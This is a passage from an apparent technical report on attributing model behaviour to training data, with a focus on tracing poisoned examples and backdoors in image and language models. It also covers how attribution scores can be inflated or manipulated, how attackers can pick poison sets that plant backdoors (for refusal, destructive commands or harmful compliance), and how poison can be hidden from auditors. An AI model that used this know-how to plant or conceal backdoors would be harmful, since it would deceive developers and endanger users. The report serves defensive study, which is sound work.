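$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

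The two gradients show whether the training example and the test example push the parameters in similar directions. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If moving the parameters in some direction barely raises the loss on the other examples, a training example that pushes them in that direction has more influence.

Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can give quite different results from looking for similar pictures. In a test with handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found training pictures of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two pictures so differently.

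The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ once for each test example. Estimating each training example's influence then requires only its gradient and a dot product.

The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 handwritten digits and picked a test digit it misclassified. They then removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit, and retrained the model after each removal. The estimated effects closely matched the actual ones.

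Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be useful for them, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

A further problem with backdoors is that a successful attack could leave each poisoned example with a small influence score, because the model has learned to fit it. Koh and Liang show that, in logistic regression, examples the model fits well get very little influence compared with those it fits badly. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the loss on the poisoned pictures ended up as low as on clean ones, or lower.

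### Cheaper and broader estimates

The simplest way to avoid the Hessian is to leave it out. One training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and this changes the test loss by about $-\eta\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these dot products over versions of the model saved during training:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

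Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters of each saved version. A high score means that training on $z$ tended to make the answer more likely. The method assumes that the steps are small, that a few saved versions represent the whole run, and that later training doesn't greatly amplify or undo the effect of a step. It may have an advantage with backdoors, because the poisoned examples should still have large gradients in the earliest versions, before the model has learned the trigger.

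Dot products also depend on the size of the gradients. Li and colleagues found that short answers produce larger gradients than long ones, so a ranking by dot product can partly reflect answer length. Many methods therefore use cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers using a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It then treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are these compressed gradients, because an influence formula is easy to compute for a linear model. TRAK averages the results over several trained networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly when its final parameters change slightly.

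Datamodels don't use gradients. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records how each one responds to the test example, and fits a formula that gives every training example a fixed weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_{\text{test}}; S')\big] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

Here $f(z_{\text{test}}; S')$ is the response of a model trained on the subset $S'$, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. This method assumes that contributions add up, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. It also takes an enormous amount of compute. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment.

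### When no single example matters

The assumption that contributions add up fails when many examples teach the same thing. The spam filter from earlier in the report shows by how much. In a very large collection of emails, *n* poisoned emails multiply the odds that a message with the unusual word is legitimate by *n* + 1. With 250 of them, the logarithm of the odds shifts by ln 251, or about 5.5. Removing one email hardly changes this:

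$$\ln 251 - \ln 250 \approx 0.004, \qquad 250 \times 0.004 \approx 1$$

Removing one email at a time would make each seem almost irrelevant, and the 250 individual contributions add up to only about 1, less than a fifth of the total effect. An influence function has the same problem because it measures the slope at the same point, where the slope is 1/251.

Deleting half of the emails also lowers the shift in log-odds by only about 0.7. If the developer finds and deletes 240 of the 250, the remaining ten still shift the log-odds by 2.4, as much as the original ten-email attack did.

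Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the total effect fairly among the training examples by averaging each one's contribution over every possible subset of the data. Each poisoned email would then get about 0.022, and the 250 values would add up to 5.5. Computing Shapley values exactly is even less practical than retraining once for each example.

In this simplified filter, even a score of 0.004 would stand out because no clean email contains the word. But in a neural network, every example has some effect on shared parameters and the estimates are noisy, so a thousand clean examples with slightly overestimated scores could easily rank above the poisoned ones.

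Khaddaj and colleagues found redundancy in a real network. In one experiment, they poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 pictures, and trained each model on a random half of the data. Each half had about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding a few more made no difference to the model's output. The measured strength of the trigger was therefore close to zero, even though the backdoor worked very well.

This measure separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with an AUC of 60.9% when the random subsets contained half the data, and 99.3% when they contained 30%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

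The spam filter behaves similarly. A random half of the data would contain about 125 poisoned emails, and adding one more would shift the log-odds by about 0.008. A random 30% would contain about 75, and adding one more would shift the log-odds by about 0.013. Smaller subsets make the effect of each poisoned example easier to see, but a developer who doesn't know how much poison there is can't easily tell which size to use.

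The effects of training examples can also depend on each other, as in Sanderson and colleagues' attack, which needed poison in both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. Removing either set of poisoned examples would stop the attack, so a test that removed one set at a time would attribute nearly the whole effect to each.

### Removing suspects in groups

One response to redundancy is to test groups of examples. Poison Forensics, a method that Shan and three colleagues published in 2022, starts from a single observed failure and works backwards. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe how it works:

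1. It treats the whole training set as suspect and sorts the examples into clusters with similar gradients.
2. It makes the model approximately "unlearn" one cluster by adjusting the parameters, without retraining from scratch.
3. If the model still makes the same mistake, it clears that cluster and drops it from the list of suspects.
4. It repeats this with the remaining examples until it can't clear any more.

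The method removes all the examples in a cluster together, so redundancy among poisoned examples doesn't matter if they are all in one cluster. But if similar poisoned examples are split between two clusters, removing one cluster leaves the other to cause the same mistake, and the method could wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

Rose and colleagues study a version of this problem in which several organisations pool private data to train a model. An earlier method, Camel, unlearns each organisation's data in turn and checks whether the mistake goes away. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, removal fails completely if even two contributors have the same poison. In the spam filter, two suppliers with 250 poisoned emails each would shift the log-odds by 6.2. Removing all of one supplier's data would still leave a shift of 5.5, so neither supplier would appear responsible.

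Their method, UTrace, instead compares the gradient of the mistaken prediction with the gradients of each contributor's examples, and combines the scores of the most relevant examples. A contributor can get a high score even if somebody else supplied the same poison. They tested it against ten kinds of attack on images, text and malware, and report that it still works when the poison is spread across several contributors.

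### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector can be used before anyone has seen the model fail. It assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, where a feature's strength is how much adding one more example with that feature changes the model's response to other examples that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger.

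The detector uses datamodels to estimate how much each training image affects the model's response to every other image. It then searches for a group of images that strongly support one another. Finding the best group would take too long, so it starts from random groups and keeps swapping images in and out while this improves the result. After many searches, it flags the images that appear most often in the resulting groups.

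The researchers tested the detector on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, in which 1.5% to 10% of the pictures contained a trigger. Before the defence, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of test pictures with the trigger. After the detector removed its top 10% of pictures (20% in one case) and the researchers retrained the networks, the proportion rose to between 83% and 85% in every version. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

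Spectral signatures failed on three of the four versions with mislabelled poison, leaving accuracy on triggered pictures at 31% or lower. Another existing defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the new detector on six of the eight versions but left accuracy at 71% on one of the others. The new detector's main advantage was therefore consistency, but it required training 100,000 models each time, which nobody could do with a large language model.

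### Tracing backdoors in language models

Li and colleagues argue that gradients with respect to a language model's parameters are a poor way to trace its behaviour, because the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of them. Their method uses the model's internal representations instead. For each training example, it records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how the state at the start of the answer should change to make that answer more likely. It records the same two things for the bad answer being traced, then ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to it.

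In their backdoor test, the researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. They poisoned 250 of these, or 5%, by adding a short marker to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. The backdoor then worked more than 99% of the time. For each bad answer, they checked what share of the 250 highest-ranked training examples were poisoned. With their method, the average was at least 99.7% for every model. With seven gradient-based methods, including influence functions, it was between 4% and 8%, compared with 5% for picking at random.

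Gradient methods worked better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on openly harmful examples without a trigger. The best one was fairly successful, although the new method still did much better. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor was harder to trace because the poisoned examples looked so much like the clean ones.

The near-perfect result also depends on the poisoned examples being alike. They all had the same marker, and so did the prompts that produced the bad answers. A developer who suspected the marker could have found the same 250 examples with a text search. A method based on similarity might do much worse if the attacker used a writing style as the trigger, or spread the attack over examples that have little in common. The score measures only similarity, so a high score is not direct evidence that removing an example from the training data would change the answer.

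In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (July 2026), Gao, Quan and colleagues tried to trace much rarer poison. They studied code-completion models with a backdoor that makes them suggest insecure code. In their method, CodeTracer, a separate language model reads the bad suggestion and describes what makes it unsafe. A code search then picks the 500 most similar training files, and the language model reads each one to decide whether it contains the same unsafe logic. CodeTracer uses neither gradients nor the backdoored model's internal state.

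For most attacks, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones (0.025%). One attack used 140 poisoned files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of 24 combinations of attack and security flaw. Poison Forensics, tested for comparison, missed between 17% and 89%, which the researchers explain by saying that the poison looks too much like ordinary code to form a separate cluster. The backdoors worked between 17% and 89% of the time before tracing, and at most 3% of the time after the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged.

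CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but in every test with 20 poisoned files, it flagged more clean files than there were poisoned ones. In one typical case, it flagged about 60 files, of which 40 were clean. A developer who only wants to delete the flagged files and retrain can ignore this error, since 40 files out of 80,000 is a tiny loss. But a developer who accused whoever wrote the flagged files would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the files.

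Some of those clean files may contain the same security mistake. CodeTracer looks for files with matching content, so it can't distinguish an attacker's insecure code from an honest programmer's. It would also do little against an attack like Phantom Transfer, in which the poisoned examples have no visible connection to the behaviour they cause.

### Connections that a text search can't find

Gradients could help in such cases, because they measure how an example changes the model rather than what it contains. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), using a problem called emergent misalignment. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the gradients of harmful answers from two such models could be used to trace those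 answers back to the insecure code.

One study compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The insecure example had the more similar gradient in 60.4% of random pairs for one model and 86.5% for the other. Gradient similarity therefore reveals a real connection that no search for harmful words would have found, but for the first model it is only a little better than guessing.

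Half of the examples were of the kind the researchers were looking for, and they weren't looking for a planted backdoor. Even an AUC of 0.865 would be far too low to find rare poisoned examples. In a dataset with a million clean examples, an average of 135,000 would rank above a poisoned one.

A score like this can still be useful as a rough filter. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compressed them, which let them process a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for ways around a model's refusals, and they mostly kept their other abilities. The removed examples looked harmless, and many involved arithmetic word problems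 or failed attempts to use software tools.

### How reliable the scores are

Most papers on attribution test a new method on tasks that its developers chose. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark with three kinds of task and found that no method did best on all of them. None of the tasks involves a backdoor, but one poses a similar problem. Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless ones, and each method must try to rank the unsafe examples first.

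Jiao and colleagues ran this task twice. In the second version, the harmless data included examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Such examples are common in real fine-tuning data because they teach models to be safe. The following scores are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, except for the classifier, which reads the text without using that model. A perfect ranking scores 1.

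| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, a gradient method that uses cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often confused a refusal with a harmful answer to the same kind of request, while the classifier hardly ever did. This suggests the methods might struggle to trace a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the poisoned examples would probably be among thousands of refusals. The classifier, however, can only find examples that are recognisably unsafe.

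Attribution did better at tracing facts. In earlier tests, the training text that supported a fact often used the same words as the question, so an ordinary search engine could find it. Jiao and colleagues made word searches harder by replacing names in the training text with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. For the largest model, BM25, a standard word-search formula, then found 31% of the relevant passages in its top 50, while cosine similarity between gradients found 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations also found 63% and takes much less computation.

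Word search can be hard to beat when the wording matches. Berdoz and colleagues trained their model for one extra step on each method's top choice and measured how much this changed the probability of a sentence the model had written. With text from Wikipedia, the average change was 159% for BM25, a word-search method, and 134% for their own method. It was 4% for TrackStar, a recent gradient-based method.

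Jiao and colleagues can't compare these scores with the ideal for large models, because removing examples one at a time and retraining would take too much computation. Even approximating that check takes hundreds of training runs. They could only do smaller checks. In one, they removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, which made it safer.

### From a small dataset to a web crawl

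Nearly all of these methods start after somebody has noticed a problem, but attackers design backdoors to stay hidden. If an agent runs an attacker's command on one organisation's computers, the victim may never realise that the model was responsible, let alone send the developer the exact prompt and answer.

The developer also needs a complete copy of the training data. An attribution method can rank only the examples it has, so if the poison is missing, a clean example will rank first. A list of web addresses is not enough, because the domains may since have changed hands. Rose and colleagues point out that contributors may be unavailable later, or privacy law may require them to delete their data. They propose storing compressed gradients during training, which a developer has to plan in advance.

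The tests also differ greatly in how rare the examples were:

| Test | Examples to find | Share of the data | What the method starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest-feature detector | 750 to 5,000 pictures | 1.5% to 10% | The training set alone |
| Representation gradients | 250 prompts and answers | 5% | One bad answer |
| Unsafe examples among harmless ones | Fewer than 100 | Less than 1% | Other unsafe examples |
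| Insecure code | 6,000 | 50% | The model's harmful answers |
| CodeTracer | 20 files in most tests | 0.025% | One bad code suggestion |

In the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. None of the tests in the table traced a backdoor from pretraining. The closest in scale is another experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which CodeTracer searched for the usual number of poisoned files among 8 million clean ones. In attacks with 20 poisoned files, those made up 0.00025% of the files, and CodeTracer missed no more than 2% of the poisoned files. This is an impressive search result, but CodeTracer doesn't use the trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether so few files could plant a backdoor at that scale, or whether a method that does use the model could trace one.

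Computing power may no longer be the main obstacle. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each was 1,000 tokens long. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, processing them would take about 12 days on the same eight processors. This estimate is rough because the time also depends on document length and model size, but a large developer could use far more computing power than that.

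Accuracy is a harder problem. To produce a list of 1,000 documents that included all 250 poisoned ones, a method could wrongly flag only 750 of the 260 million clean documents, or about three in a million. Li and colleagues' test had only 4,750 clean examples, far too few to measure an error rate that low. A method that wrongly ranked one clean example in 10,000 above the poison would often get a perfect score on their test, but it would rank 26,000 clean documents above the poison when run on all 260 million.

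## How attribution scores can be manipulated

The tests in the previous section measured how well attribution methods work when nobody is trying to mislead them, but some people have a reason to change a score once it affects money or blame. If a developer pays data sellers according to how much their data contributed to a model, each seller gains by raising their own data's scores. A company training a model might want credit to go to a business partner, or blame for a bad answer to fall on someone else's data. An attacker who plants poison wants it to score low, so nobody traces the model's behaviour back to them.

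Manipulation can give a harmless example an undeserved high score, give a harmful example a low score, or produce a correct score calculated on the wrong dataset. Most experiments so far have studied the first case.

### Sellers who inflate their pay

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, consider a developer who regularly buys new data and retrains a model on it. The developer has a set of test cases. For each one, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the *k* training examples with the highest attribution scores. The other examples earn nothing, because low scores are less reliable. A seller's share of the payments is

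$$c(Z_a) = \frac{1}{k\,|V|} \sum_{z \in Z_a} \sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, \tau(z, v) \in \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\tau(z', v) : z' \in Z\}\big) \Big]$$

Here $Z_a$ is the seller's data, $Z$ is the whole training set, $V$ is the set of test cases, and $\tau(z, v)$ is the score of training example $z$ for test case $v$. The bracket is 1 if the example is among the top *k* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of payments the seller receives. With 1,000 test cases and *k* equal to 100, the developer makes 100,000 payments. A seller who supplies 1% of the training data would receive about 1,000 of them if the seller's data is of average quality.

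The seller can only make small changes to real examples, and can't see the developer's training data, test cases, model weights or scores. But most of the training data stays the same between rounds, so the seller can use what they know about the current model to prepare data for the next one.

Wang and colleagues tested two attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains models. The seller trains stand-in models on similar data and adjusts the examples for sale until they score highly on those models. A simple gradient dot product was enough to guide the changes, even when the developer used a more sophisticated attribution method.

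The Outlier Attack requires only query access to the current model. It works because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual examples, which the model fits badly. The seller slightly alters real examples until the model is less confident in the right answer, without changing their labels. A false label would be easier to notice, and the developer might find that the example's influence was harmful.

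An honest developer can use the same tendency to find wrong labels. Koh and Liang gave 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label, then used influence scores to decide which emails a person should check first. This found the wrong labels faster than checking emails at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

The following table shows the seller's payment after each attack, as a percentage of what the unaltered data would have earned:

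| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | Influence functions | 456% | 644% |
| A smaller set of digits, small neural network | Shapley values | 286% | 195% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | Not tested | 263% |

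A figure of 200% means that the payment doubled. Wang and colleagues report a ratio of 456%, but the payment shares they print give 487%. In the largest increase, the seller supplied 100 of 11,000 pictures, and their share of the payments rose from 0.98% to 6.31%. The Shadow Attack also worked on CIFAR-10 when the stand-in models had a different design from the developer's, though the increase was slightly smaller, at 206%.

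Wang and colleagues also added random noise of the same size to the pictures to test whether the careful choice of changes mattered. The noise barely changed the seller's share in the two MNIST tests. On CIFAR-10, however, noise alone raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of the increase from the Outlier Attack. The evidence that the choice of changes matters is therefore weakest for the largest image model they tested.

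The language model was also very small, with four layers and a context of 64 characters. The attack replaced 15 characters in each altered passage, which a person would probably notice, so the result doesn't show that a seller could do this to text without being caught.

An inflated score may be calculated correctly. The altered pictures may really have had more effect on the model, since a network has to adjust more to fit an unusual example. The mistake would then be to treat a large effect as a valuable contribution. Wang and colleagues' two measures only track which examples rank highly enough to earn a payment, so they can't show whether the altered pictures improved the developer's model. Under the payment rule, a small change in score can also decide whether an example earns anything, because the top 100 examples all earn the same amount and the rest earn nothing.

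Attribution scores can be manipulated even when sellers don't hand over their data. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to its parameters while keeping their data private. A group of hospitals might do this and divide the funding according to each hospital's measured contribution. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant could raise its score by adding small batches of synthetic examples from classes that its own data lacked. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, and defences that look for unusual updates didn't detect the change. In one example, most of the honest participants' shares fell, but a few stayed the same or rose slightly, so one participant's manipulation could change what the others are paid.

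### Trainers who change the model

In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) consider a dishonest trainer who shifts the model's parameters so that a chosen training example will rank highly, then calculates the influence scores correctly. The trainer leaves the training data unchanged and tries to keep the model's accuracy close to that of an honestly trained model. The trainer might do this for a data seller in return for part of the payment.

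Making up influence scores would be simpler than manipulating the model, but an auditor who can supply test examples could detect it. The formula for influence scores gives them a recognisable mathematical structure, and the auditor can check whether the reported scores have it. Scores computed from a manipulated model pass this check because they follow from the formula.

The manipulation is possible because models with similar accuracy can depend on different training examples. Yadav and colleagues tested it on logistic regression models that classified pictures using features from a ready-made network. On each of three datasets, they picked 50 training pictures at random and tried to make each one the most influential in the dataset:

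| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Success with at most a 3-point loss of accuracy | Success with no limit | Accuracy lost with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen picture more weight during training, a more obvious approach, never moved it to first place.

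On CIFAR-10, a three-point loss of accuracy would raise the error rate from 10.2% to 13.2%, an increase of almost a third. A buyer with no honestly trained model for comparison might not notice, but a developer who had trained a similar model before probably would. The attack was also less reliable when the scores were calculated with new test pictures. The chosen picture often no longer ranked first, though it was more likely to stay within a larger group of high-ranking examples.

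Yadav and colleagues proved that some datasets contain an example that a trainer can't give a high attribution rank, whatever parameters they choose for a logistic regression model.

Another version of the attack doesn't change accuracy at all. The trainer multiplies every parameter of a two-class logistic regression model by the same positive number. The model gives the same answers as before, but with different confidence, and influence scores depend on confidence. Suppose two training examples are identical in every way that matters to the formula, except that the model classifies one correctly by a margin of 1 and the other by a margin of 3. The size of an example's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so the ratio between the two gradients is

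$$\frac{\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(-3)} \approx 5.7 \quad \text{before doubling the parameters, and} \quad \frac{\sigma(-2)}{\sigma(-6)} \approx 48 \quad \text{after}$$

With these illustrative numbers, doubling the parameters makes one example look far more influential than the other, although every prediction stays the same. In experiments, Yadav and colleagues used this scaling to sabotage a method that relies on influence scores to make another model fairer. The gap between groups in how often that model gave a favourable answer grew by up to 16%, while its accuracy stayed similar.

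These results are all for logistic regression, and Yadav and colleagues leave attacks on large models to later work. It may be easier to mislead people about a large model without tampering with it, because attribution methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods had already contradicted it. Anyone who relies on a score should therefore ask whether its supplier chose the method before or after seeing the results.

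### Possible defences against inflated scores

Yadav and colleagues suggested two defences but didn't test either. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly, or an auditor could check whether the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. Manipulation generally moves a logistic regression model away from that minimum. The check would be much less useful for a neural network, since even an honest trainer usually stops before reaching a minimum.

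A defence against sellers would have to limit how far a small change in the data can move a score. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives provable limits of this kind. A developer could use them to check whether an example's place in the top *k* was secure or whether a small alteration could have put it there. For deep networks, however, the simplest way to calculate the limits gives ranges too wide to rule anything out, because small changes in directions where the data normally varies very little have an outsized effect on the scores. The paper proposes measuring changes in a way that compensates for this.

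These limits apply to small changes in the data, so they wouldn't stop a trainer who leaves the data alone and alters the model. Gao, Hui and colleagues call for scoring methods that resist manipulation and give participants no reason to attempt it, but leave developing such methods to future work.

### Attribution as a tool for attackers

An attacker can also use attribution to make poison more effective. An influence function can estimate how a small change to a training picture would affect the model's answer to a particular test picture, which is what the attacker needs to know. Koh and Liang used this to attack a classifier of dogs and fish, the task on which Shafahi and colleagues later tested feature collision. The classifier got 591 of 600 test pictures right. For each of the 591, they tried to make it wrong by altering only a few of the 1,800 training pictures:

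| Training pictures altered | Test pictures the model then got wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one |

They attacked each test picture separately, with a different altered training set. In another experiment, they attacked 30 test pictures of one dog at once, and altering a single training picture changed the model's answer for 16 of them. The altered picture contained both a dog and a fish. Ambiguous pictures like this are good ones to alter because the model is unsure of them, which gives them a lot of influence.

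The classifier was easy to attack in some ways. Training changed only its last layer, as in the feature-collision test, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training data. The changes to the pictures were too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, so saving an altered picture in that format would have removed them. In the network's features, though, the altered pictures moved about as far as the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class, so a defender who examined the features might have detected them.

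Influence functions have been less useful for poisoning language models than image models. *Infusion* (2026) uses them to choose and alter existing training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), these alterations reliably changed behaviour only in image models, and their effect in language models faded with longer training.

One reason is that an attacker needs a set of examples that work well together, while attribution methods usually score examples one at a time. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison: Learning to Select Poison Sets for Stronger LLM Backdoor Attacks* (not the 2023 *Pick your Poison* mentioned earlier), measured how much the choice of set matters. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of backdoor, which made it refuse ordinary requests, write a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. For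 each backdoor, they varied which examples they poisoned but kept the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

They then compared several ways of choosing the set. Each one could try out a certain number of sets by fine-tuning a model and measuring the result:

| How the attacker chose the set | Fine-tuning runs | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
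| At random, average result | 1,500 | 24% |
| Best attribution method | 10 | 40% |
| At random, best set found | 1,500 | 56% |
| Best attribution method | 1,500 | 56% |
| Trained predictor | 1,500 | 77% |

The predictor is a small language model that takes a whole set of poisoned examples and estimates how well the set will work. Muhamed and colleagues trained it on the results of earlier fine-tuning runs. It resembles the datamodels in the previous section but doesn't assume that the examples' contributions simply add up. It can estimate the effect of a huge number of sets with little compute, so the attacker has to test only the most promising ones.

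Attribution helped an attacker limited to ten runs, but with 1,500 runs it did no better on average than trying random sets and keeping the best one. Searching a larger pool for high-scoring sets could even weaken the attack. In a test with a smaller model, expanding the pool from 900 examples to 50,000 produced sets with higher scores, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

The effects of the examples were clearly not additive. Muhamed and colleagues built sets of four by adding one example at a time, and the best set worked 76% of the time in the refusal test, while four copies of the best single example never worked.

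The 77% average comes from small training sets, each with 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisoned ones. With about 1,000 clean examples and more poison, sets chosen using the same predictor worked 58% to 80% of the time. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without adding poison, the attack failed completely under their usual training method. Under a more common method that updates the model on small batches, it still worked up to 71% of the time in individual runs. They didn't test poison planted in pretraining, or whether existing defences would catch the sets they chose.

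An attacker can use this approach without access to a model's weights. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a service that lets customers fine-tune it. After 200 runs, they had a set that worked 72% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for random sets. They estimate that the computing for an attack on the Llama model would cost roughly $75 to $150.

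Most of the poison counts earlier in this report come from experiments that didn't search for the most effective set of examples. An attacker who did might need fewer, at least in fine-tuning. A defence that works against randomly chosen poison may also do worse against a carefully chosen set.

### Harmful examples with low scores

A poisoned example can get a low score even if nobody tries to hide it, as redundant poison and Li and colleagues' backdoor test showed. Influence functions can underestimate the effect of a single poisoned example too. They assume that removing an example leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. In reality, the example supplies part of the curvature that holds the parameters in place, so they move further without it. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this. For logistic regression, the corrected influence is

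$$\text{rescaled influence}_i = \frac{\text{influence}_i}{1 - h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the curvature in its own direction example $i$ supplies. If $h_i$ is 0.01, the correction is only about 1%. If it is 0.9, the estimate becomes ten times larger. High values are more common when a model has many parameters for each training example. The error is therefore largest for examples that few others resemble, and a poisoned example of this kind could rank below clean examples that had less effect.

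Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this by adding a mislabeled picture of a car or truck to a classifier's training data, then estimating how removing it would change the model's answer for the same picture. The classifier was again a logistic regression model that used features from a fixed network. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the effect, while the corrected version came close to the result of retraining. The experiment measured how accurate the estimates were, but not how often a developer would find the poisoned picture among thousands of clean ones.

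The correction doesn't solve the problem of redundant poison, because it still estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each example. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that this works well when examples have largely separate effects on the model, but 250 documents that all teach the same backdoor are unlikely to meet that condition.

For large language models, a low influence score is weak evidence that an example is harmless. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which influence estimates only loosely matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples.

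It is less clear whether an attacker could deliberately lower the scores while keeping the attack effective. Stand-in models like those in the Shadow Attack could presumably help an attacker look for examples with low scores instead of high ones. But poison has to influence the model to work, so the attacker would have to exploit a gap between the real influence and the estimate. Redundant examples create such a gap, and Muhamed and colleagues found that a set's scores can be a poor guide to how well the set works. These results suggest that such an attack is possible, but neither study tried to hide poison from an attribution method.

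### Correct scores for the wrong dataset

Attribution methods can rank only the examples they are given, so a dishonest trainer could train on poisoned data, remove the poisoned examples and give an auditor the rest. The auditor might then calculate every score correctly and find nothing suspicious. None of the experiments in this section tests this deception, but its possibility follows directly from how the methods work.

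The same thing can happen by accident. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, as CC3M is, someone who downloads it again to investigate an old model may score many pictures that the model never saw. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model has a similar problem if the backdoor came from pretraining. Scores for the fine-tuning data would show only which of the developer's own examples had the most effect.

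In a simple model, an auditor can detect missing data by retraining the model. In the spam-filter example, retraining without the ten poisoned emails would bring the ratio for the unusual word from about 10.9 back to 1, so the auditor would know that the filter had learned from something else. With logistic regression, the auditor might not have to retrain. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples balance, so if some examples are missing, the remaining gradients will usually no longer balance. Yadav and colleagues suggest this check for a manipulated model, but a failure wouldn't show whether the trainer had altered the parameters or withheld data.

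Neither check is easy to apply to a large language model, because retraining costs too much and a different random seed can change the result. An auditor would need other evidence that the dataset they received is the one the trainer used, such as a commitment to its contents that the trainer made before training began.

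## Records of where data came from and how the model was trained

An auditor who wants evidence of what a trainer used can start with a hash, which a computer can calculate almost instantly, but it is much harder to prove that a model came from a particular dataset.

### What each record establishes

A content hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but it doesn't show who computed it. If an attacker can replace both the file and its published hash, the two will still match when a user compares them.

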